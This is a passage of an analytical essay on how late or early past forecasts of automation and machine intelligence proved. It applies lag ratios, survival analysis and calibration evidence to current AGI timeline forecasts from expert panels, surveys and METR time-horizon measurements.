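| Bellamy: release from work at 45 | Social | 1888 | 112 | ≥138 | ≥1.2 | Wrong | Missed |
| Asimov: few routine jobs | Social | 1964 | 50 | ≥62 | ≥1.2 | – | Missed |
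| Turing: undisputed talk of thinking machines | Social | 1950 | 50 | ≥76 | ≥1.5 | – | Missed |
| RAND: universal language | Social | 1964 | 31 | ≥62 | ≥2.0 | Wrong | Missed |
| Leavitt and Whisler: fewer managers | Social | 1958 | 31 | ≥68 | ≥2.2 | Partly right | Missed |
| Wiener: mass unemployment | Social | 1949 | 20 | ≥77 | ≥3.9 | Right | Missed |
| RAND: a quarter of workers displaced | Social | 1964 | 11 | ≥62 | ≥5.6 | – | Missed |
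| Simon and Newell: psychology as programs | Social | 1957 | 10 | ≥69 | ≥6.9 | – | Missed |

### How late the typical event was

The ratios of actual to forecast waiting time run from 0.7 to at least 6.9. The median is 2.2, so a typical ten-year forecast would have meant a wait of at least 22 years. Only four events came sooner than forecast, and 37 forecast dates were too early. The remaining forecast, by Keynes, runs until 2030.

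The 21 events that have happened took on average 2.3 times as long as predicted. Including the 21 that have not happened, counting only the wait so far for each, raises the average to 2.6. That is too low because those waits are continuing. If none of these events happens, the average will rise by about 0.1 every four or five years.

The median is usually safer, but not when half the forecasts are unresolved. Nine of the unresolved forecasts still have ratios below 2.2, and each ratio will rise above 2.2 if the wait lasts long enough.

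Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Their usual answer, the Kaplan–Meier method, keeps each case in the count only for as long as anyone knows its fate. Applied here, it takes the ratios in rising order. By 1.08, where Michie's poll came true, four forecasts have been fulfilled and two (Keynes's week and RAND's living standard) have dropped out, because they have so far reached only 0.96 and 1.03. That leaves 36. One of the 36 comes true at this point, so the share still waiting falls by a thirty-sixth. Repeating the step at each fulfilled forecast gives

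share still waiting = product of (1 − 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number left in the count each time. The share falls below half at a ratio of 3.9.

That estimate is probably too high. The method assumes that forecasts that drop out would have continued like those that remain, but the early dropouts here are mostly long-range forecasts, which may have lower ratios. The typical ratio is between 2.2 and 3.9. Even that range is somewhat doubtful because the 42 forecasts are not independent. RAND's panel supplied 17 of them and Good supplied four.

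### Records, judgement and physical work

All 26 forecasts about judgement and physical work were too early, with median ratios of at least 3.3 for judgement and at least 2.6 for physical work. The six forecasts about information have a median ratio of 0.85. All six come from RAND's automation panel, which makes the sample narrow but also provides a control, since the same people forecast everything in the same months. The panel forecast both legal searching and grammatical translation for 1974 to 1979, but legal searching took nine years and translation took 52.

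There are exceptions on both sides. Michie's respondents were off by only four years, if desk work alone is enough to fulfill their forecast. Driverless trains came only a few years late, perhaps because a train on its own track never has to find its way or pick anything up. Automatic libraries took 33 years, although they only handle records.

Larger sets of forecasts show the same pattern. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* found that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication did far better than the rest of their 100 forecasts. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored the accuracy of 81 forecasts for 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Sensors did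 best, at 0.95, and weapons fired at visible targets did worst, at 0.50. The probability of a gap this large between the two groups arising by chance is 0.4%, or 3.5% if half-right forecasts count as wrong.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers did better than most. Surprisingly, so did forecasts about robots, and their data didn't explain why. The most likely reason is that they excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers. It is much easier to foresee a robot that already exists in a laboratory than a robotic household servant decades away.

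Forecasters were right about some uses of computers, such as searching legal cases, but wrong about translation and diagnosis. The falling costs that Albright credited were nearly enough to make legal searches practical, but translation also needed a method that nobody had in 1964.

### The right function by another mechanism

Only seven of the fulfilled forecasts named a mechanism clearly enough to score, and four of those named the wrong one (chess, newspapers, driverless cars and automatic plants). Turing and Wells got the mechanism mostly right, and Simon and Newell got it partly right for theorems.

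This pattern rests on well-known examples, because seven cases are too few to establish a rate and none of the large studies scored the predicted mechanisms. Kott and Perconti came closest to doing so. They gave partial credit because the technical approach to a problem can change so much in thirty years that a plain yes or no would be unfair.

Forecasters who got the mechanism right could still get the date wrong. Turing expected machines to learn and Good expected a very large neural network, but the dates they gave were too early. Their ratios of 1.5 and at least 1.7 are well below the median for judgement, but both were forecasting at least 35 years ahead, which tends to keep the ratio low.

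### Social effects

None of the ten social forecasts has come true, while 21 of the 32 technical ones have. This comparison exaggerates the difference because writers keep returning to failed predictions of mass unemployment. But in Wise's count of American forecasts, which were not chosen for their fame, predictions of a technology's effects were also significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

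*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more, mostly from government reports. Of the 91 about the economy, 17 succeeded (18%), compared with 37% for technology. Population forecasts did best of the large groups, at 41%, so predictions about people are not always worse than predictions about technology. Population forecasters can start from the people already alive, but nobody has an equivalent starting point for predicting how people will spend their time once machines do the work.

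The best social forecasts before 1980 also started from measured data. Keynes forecast incomes this way and got them right, but he guessed at working hours. The government's projections of occupations for 1975 used existing employment figures. Simon is a partial exception, since he correctly predicted the direction of employment mainly through economic reasoning.

### Experts, methods and time spans

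Fye and colleagues tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its subject, its source and the maturity of the technology, affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time span had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best for predicting when. The research project began with 310 checked forecasts, and a 2012 extension checked 1,055 more or less specific predictions out of 2,279 extracted from 300 documents, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

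Mullins found a similar gap between methods in long-range forecasts. Those that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 17%. But almost all the expert forecasts came from one document, RAND's 1964 study. The trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates ranging from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space. A forecast's subject may therefore matter as much as its method. Only about a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, so the experts did poorly at predicting whether something would happen as well as when.

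Expertise in the subject did little to improve accuracy in the other counts, and Wise found that it did not help at all. In Tetlock's study, specialists forecasting three to five years ahead in their own field gave probabilities that were off by about 16 percentage points. People forecasting outside their field were off by about 14, according to the figures that Open Philanthropy reprints. The 42 forecasts can't test this properly, because nearly all came from experts. They do suggest that the method of collecting opinions matters. Michie's poll of ordinary researchers has the lowest ratio of any forecast about judgement, and the well-known scientists who volunteered dates did worse.

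The evidence conflicts on whether longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Kott and Perconti report that in Fye's study, 38–39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Mullins found no such decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years and 37% above twenty. Both studies counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the predicted period on either side, so a ten-year forecast had a target seven years wide and a thirty-year forecast had one 19 years wide. Mullins calculated that a random guess would hit the first target 12% of the time and the second 32% of the time. The similar success rates Mullins found therefore mean that the shorter forecasts did much better than chance and the longer ones only slightly better.

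In the table, forecasts of twenty years or less look worse than longer ones, with a median ratio of 3.6 compared with 1.5. Much of the difference arises because too little time has passed for the longer forecasts to miss by large ratios. A 1930 forecast for 2030, for example, cannot yet be wrong by a factor of four. By Fye's 30% rule, six of the 42 forecasts succeed, which is also 14%, though the exact match is a coincidence.

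Both studies also concluded that forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early. This seems to contradict the 37 early dates in the table, but the studies could measure the error only for events that had happened. In Mullins's sample, 236 of 423 forecasts had come true, and most of the other 187 had dates that had already passed. Leaving those out hides most of the optimism. The expert forecasts, nearly all of them RAND's, came true about six years earlier than predicted on average, but only because this average excludes the two thirds that never came true.

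### Sceptics

The sceptics were largely right that the methods of their day would stall, but Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were wrong to say "never".

This pattern comes from a few documents that people still read because of the arguments they started. Nobody has counted the forgotten sceptics, so we don't know how common the pattern was. Even these documents include exceptions. The ALPAC committee never called machine translation impossible, Lighthill's doubts about robots still stand, and the date Bar-Hillel relayed for reading machines was too early.

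Sceptics' predictions would be easier to score if more of them gave dates. In 1977 an international workshop on energy predicted that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and because the prediction gave a date, Mullins could mark it correct.

### Why one study found 76% and another 37%

Two studies that Muehlhauser cites seem to conflict on whether long-range forecasting works. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, put the average accuracy of the military forecasts they assessed at 76%. Mullins counted 47 of 128 technology forecasts as successes, or 37%.

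Much of the gap comes from how the forecasts were marked. Kott and Perconti took theirs from publications of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to judge them. A forecast received full marks if anyone in a technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally by 2020, however early that happened. Near misses received partial marks. Mullins treated an early arrival as a failure. RAND's panel expected automated legal searching between 1971 and 1988, and Mullins's team marked this wrong because they dated its arrival to 1970. If they had chosen 1973, when the Lexis service opened, the forecast would have passed.

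In Mullins's figures, 36% of the forecasts across all subjects succeeded under the timing rule, but 56% had come true at some point. As a rough estimate, dropping the rule would therefore close about half the gap.

The choice of forecasts probably explains much of the rest. The military writers predicted laser-guided tank ammunition and drones that point lasers at targets, which were modest steps from weapons that armies already had, while RAND's panels predicted fusion power and people on Mars. The graders may also have been generous, since they had spent 20 to 30 years developing similar technology. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) does not count the important technologies that its forecasters missed. It puts their accuracy at "76% or better". The figure rises to 81% if every forecast that was at least half right counts as correct, and to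 89% if a forecast only had to point towards a promising line of research.

### Hit rates and difficulty

Even if these studies had all marked predictions the same way, their hit rates could not be used to rank them, because some predictions are easier than others. Suppose one forecaster gets eight out of ten predictions right where an ordinary reader of the time would have got nine, and another gets four out of ten where the ordinary reader would have got one. The second forecaster has half the hit rate but much more insight. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found no long-range study that had solved this problem.

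Some researchers have compared forecasts with chance instead of with what an ordinary reader would have predicted. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study that made 18 predictions about mental health care, nine of things that would happen and nine of things that would not. Thirty years later, 13 of them (72%) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something. But chance is a weak comparison, because an attentive nurse might have scored 72% too.

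Mullins's figures don't support the claim that every method beat a random guess at a date. Mullins calculated that such a guess would succeed 21% of the time, but the expert forecasts scored 17%. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, so passing it proved little. Muehlhauser did not find the random guess a convincing baseline either. Many of the forecasts, such as the one that fusion would not matter in 2000, were not about when something would first happen.

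The projections of American occupations for 1975 allow a better comparison because they can be measured against an assumption of no change, and they were clearly more accurate. RAND's predicted dates and the military forecasts have no such baseline, because nobody asked a group of outsiders in 1964 or 1996 what they expected.

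## What the record implies for today's AI forecasts

All 26 of the old dates for machine judgement and physical work were too early, so it is tempting to stretch today's dates by the same proportion. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, produced a good date to try this on. It asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would exist. It meant a commercially available AI system that

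- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel would agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

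### Multiplying the date

The experts' date of 2050 was 24 years away. Multiplying that by Turing's lag ratio of about 1.5 gives 36 years, or 2062. Multiplying it by Simon and Newell's ratio of 4 for chess gives 96 years, or 2122. The 2122 date contradicts the question, because the experts were assuming that AGI would come this century.

The adjusted date depends almost entirely on which old forecast supplies the ratio. Michie's 1972 poll is the closest match, since he too questioned a group of researchers instead of waiting for them to volunteer forecasts. Its ratio of 1.1 gives 2052. Multiplying the poll's own 50 years by 2.2, the median ratio for the old forecasts, would have made it less accurate. It would have predicted human-level machines in 2082, more than half a century after the arrival of models that can do most desk work.

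The 2050 date also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, much as people quote Good's 1958 estimate without its condition. Including that chance makes the probability of AGI about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%). The probability then reaches 50% in about 2057, before any correction for optimism.

### How recent forecasts have fared

Multiplying forecasters' timelines would make sense if they still predicted advances too early. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a forecasting competition website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters showed no overall bias, but they expected too little progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and too much growth in computing power and the number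 of papers. Their average log score was 0.70, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17, so these forecasters beat chance only narrowly. Most of the questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports surveys of 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The writer Scott Alexander scored the first two surveys in 2023. His *Through a Glass Darkly* found that six milestones in the 2016 survey came earlier than the median forecast date and six came later or were overdue. The researchers' forecast that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023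 was exactly right.

The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine milestones had arrived before their median dates and none after. That count is a little unfair, because Alexander scored the survey in 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late. But researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early, and a well-calibrated group would have had about three such surprises among 32 milestones. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey, though researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019.

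Alexander suspects that people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the shift that would result if people always gave the same number of years.

In the 2016 survey, the same people forecast both mental and physical work. They expected AI to take 50 years, until 2066, to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. It took ten years at most, a lag ratio of 0.2 or less. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best people by about the end of 2021. None can do so yet, so the ratio is at least 1.9. Physical abilities are still arriving later than forecast, as they did for RAND's panel, but mathematical ability is now arriving earlier than forecast.

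In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In December 2024 the median date was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. The 2024 forecast's lag ratio is about 0.06. Anyone who had multiplied the forecast wait by 1.5 to correct for optimism would have expected the event shortly before 2070.

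#### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. The last column below gives the actual change as a percentage of the change the median forecaster expected, so a figure above 100% means the forecast was too low.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of forecast change |
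|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
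| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The forecasts of test scores were good and the two about society were poor, which matches Wise's finding for 1890 to 1940. Forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public concern. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

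The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act independently and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, though three questions are too few to show much.

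Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts for 2026. He had estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two passed $100 billion by July. Todd had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or total employment.

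#### One wrong number

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, the most careful of the early 2020s, shows how such an error can arise. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, using the brain as one of several guides, and then how soon somebody could afford it. Her median date was in the early 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, finds that she was roughly right about spending and the price of chips. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

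The model multiplies the growth in computation by the growth in efficiency. She expected the product to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. The time needed to cover a gap of twelve powers of ten at a constant rate is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

which is about 22 years at 3.6 and 12 years at 10.7. A later version of the model gives about 2030 when someone puts in the observed figures.

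Cotra based her estimate of efficiency gains mainly on one paper about an old image-recognition task, where the computation needed had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to about 32 months, equivalent to a 30% gain a year, because she thought progress on human-level AI would be harder. This cautious adjustment made her estimate less accurate. She wrote that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

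Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026, which she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes successfully half the time. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. By the end of 2026, the horizon would reach 16 hours if the trend since 2019 continued, 43 hours on the trend since 2024, and 54 hours on the trend of 2025 alone. Cotra guessed 24 hours. A model released in February had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by December.

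#### Forecasts that were still too early

Some recent AI forecasts have failed as older ones did, by expecting things too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had reached their deadlines by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was right. The other four were all too early, including the claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Todd also found that company leaders were slightly too early, by up to a year on things they expected within six months.

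Early progress was also slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, so each predicted year was taking about a year and a half. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised the figure to about 75%, a lag ratio of 1.3.

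The same team then erred in the other direction, by underestimating how fast AI would progress. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's research was speeding up. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself must now be making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance. They now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes others who moved their dates earlier,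 as well as many sceptics.

### How much of the old record carries over

Today's forecasters have some advantages. Many state probabilities, so anyone can test their calibration, which is impossible for Butler or Bellamy. They also have measured trends to extend, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from numerical data were more accurate than opinions. But the 2022 survey shows that people can state probabilities and still be badly calibrated, and extending Cotra's three trends gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of three for the same December.

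Today's AI forecasts have shorter horizons than the older ones only for some questions. The forecasts that did well were made about a year ahead, for tests with published scores. The panel's date for AGI was 24 years away, the same distance as in the RAND panel's 1964 forecast of household robots by 1988.

The best argument against applying the old ratios is that those for machine judgement mostly measure how long the world had to wait for one invention. Six of the eleven fulfilled forecasts about machine judgement came true between 2023 and 2026, all through language models. Applying their ratios to a forecast made in 2026 assumes that AI still needs another invention of that size. It may, since nobody has a robot that can clear an untidy kitchen, and some researchers think that language models lack something essential for mental work too. But anyone who expects present methods to be enough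 has little reason to multiply by 2 or 4. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's forecast partly because he expected a new method to overtake her calculations. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such method has appeared, but AI has still improved faster than she forecast.

Vague endpoints are as much of a problem as ever. In 2016 Grace's team asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. They also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which ought to mean the same thing, and the answer was 2138. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for the first question, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 2026 panel gave a later date, 2050, for a milestone that ought to be easier because it excludes physical work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review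 of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to wording as a main weakness of expert surveys.

The answers also depend on who gives them. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff may know more, but people who expect a great deal of AI are also more likely to take a job at an AI company. Todd's results favour the better-informed groups, since AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public.

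Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who dismissed worries about advanced AI in 2015, goes further. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) now trusts the community that took AI seriously then. He has good examples, such as a 2024 forecast that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Actual spending was on course for $650 to 700 billion. But people notice this community because it was right, and the same selection effect applies to Watkins. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong.

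Forecasts of social effects have improved least. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from ordinary inventions to the rise of humans, and experts gave "technology of the century" a 35% chance. Reasonable people could disagree in 2040 about whether that had happened. About 68% of the experts also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, and nobody has said how to measure that either.

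### Reading a forecast

Since the old errors and the new ones mostly run in opposite directions, a fixed correction is likely to do harm. Alexander warns against replacing the judgement of hundreds of forecasters with a number invented on the spot to offset their supposed bias. A reader can still do four useful things with a forecast:

1. Separate its timing, mechanism and social effect, and judge each alone.
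2. Write down exactly what would count as the event, and who would decide.
3. Widen the range of dates in both directions.
4. Choose checkpoints due within a year or two, and decide in advance what each result would mean.

The panel's date of 2050 shows how this works.

The panel's definition is unusually clear, but the answer depends on whether most panellists agree that AGI exists. They might disagree for years over a few occupations, because the definition requires success in every one. A better test would list 100 non-physical occupations and have employers compare an AI system's work with that of strong professionals, without knowing which was which. It would record the dates when AI succeeded in 90 of the occupations and in all 100.

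The exact terms of a forecast can matter a great deal. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) counts only a proof that an AI system produced independently and a peer-reviewed journal has published, so the question can stay open long after mathematicians accept the proof. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a vague forecast, defines Anthropic's "powerful AI" precisely enough to test, and then puts the chance of its arriving on time at about 6%.

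The 2050 date is not tied to any stated method, so it probably mixes two views. AGI could arrive within a few years if more computing and further training of present models are enough, or much later than 2050 if something is missing. A reader who strongly favors one view has reason to move the date accordingly, but chess computers, driverless cars and home newspapers all arrived by methods that the forecasters did not expect.

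The panel gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, after allowing for the chance that it does not come this century. Dividing the shortest wait, 13 years, by 1.5 and multiplying the longest, 39 years, by 1.5 gives 20% by about 2035 and 60% by about 2085. The chance by 2100 then has to fall too, from 80% to perhaps 65%. No study shows that 1.5 is the right factor, but past errors have often exceeded a factor of two in each direction. Forecasters' changes of mind also support a wide range. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), they mostly shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026.

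The panel also forecast a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of AGI by 2035 and thinks such an early result is three times as likely if AGI comes by then as if it comes later or never. The chance rises to 43% (odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4), and the date by which AGI is as likely as not moves to the early 2040s. If the result is only 1.5 times as likely, the chance rises to 27% and that date is in the mid-2050s. This one judgement changes the date by more than ten years, and Cotra's forecast went wrong because of a single number of this kind, so anyone who does the calculation should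 try several values.

The next checkpoint is a horizon of eight hours, which the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts' forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies doubling about every seven months, which matches the trend since 2019. Their forecast of eight hours by the end of 2030 implies doubling only every 39 months after that, so they either expected a sharp slowdown or did not compare their two answers. If the seven-month trend continues, models will reach eight hours in about February 2027. If they have not done so by the end of 2028, that would be a reason to expect AGI later.

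Time horizons may not remain a useful checkpoint, however. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In February, the estimate of the task length at which the best model succeeds half the time already ranged from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the longest tasks in the test. Revenue is a cruder measure, but it has no upper limit.

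A date for AGI, even a correct one, is a poor guide to when people will lose work. AGI by this definition may cost up to five times as much as the people it outperforms. A firm that pays a lawyer $100 an hour would have little reason to pay $500 for an AI system unless its work was much better or faster. If the system's cost halved every year, it would cost the same as the lawyer after a little over two years, so jobs could change some years after the panel's date. They could also change before it, because employers need only a system that is good enough for some tasks. Young Americans' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has already fallen behind.
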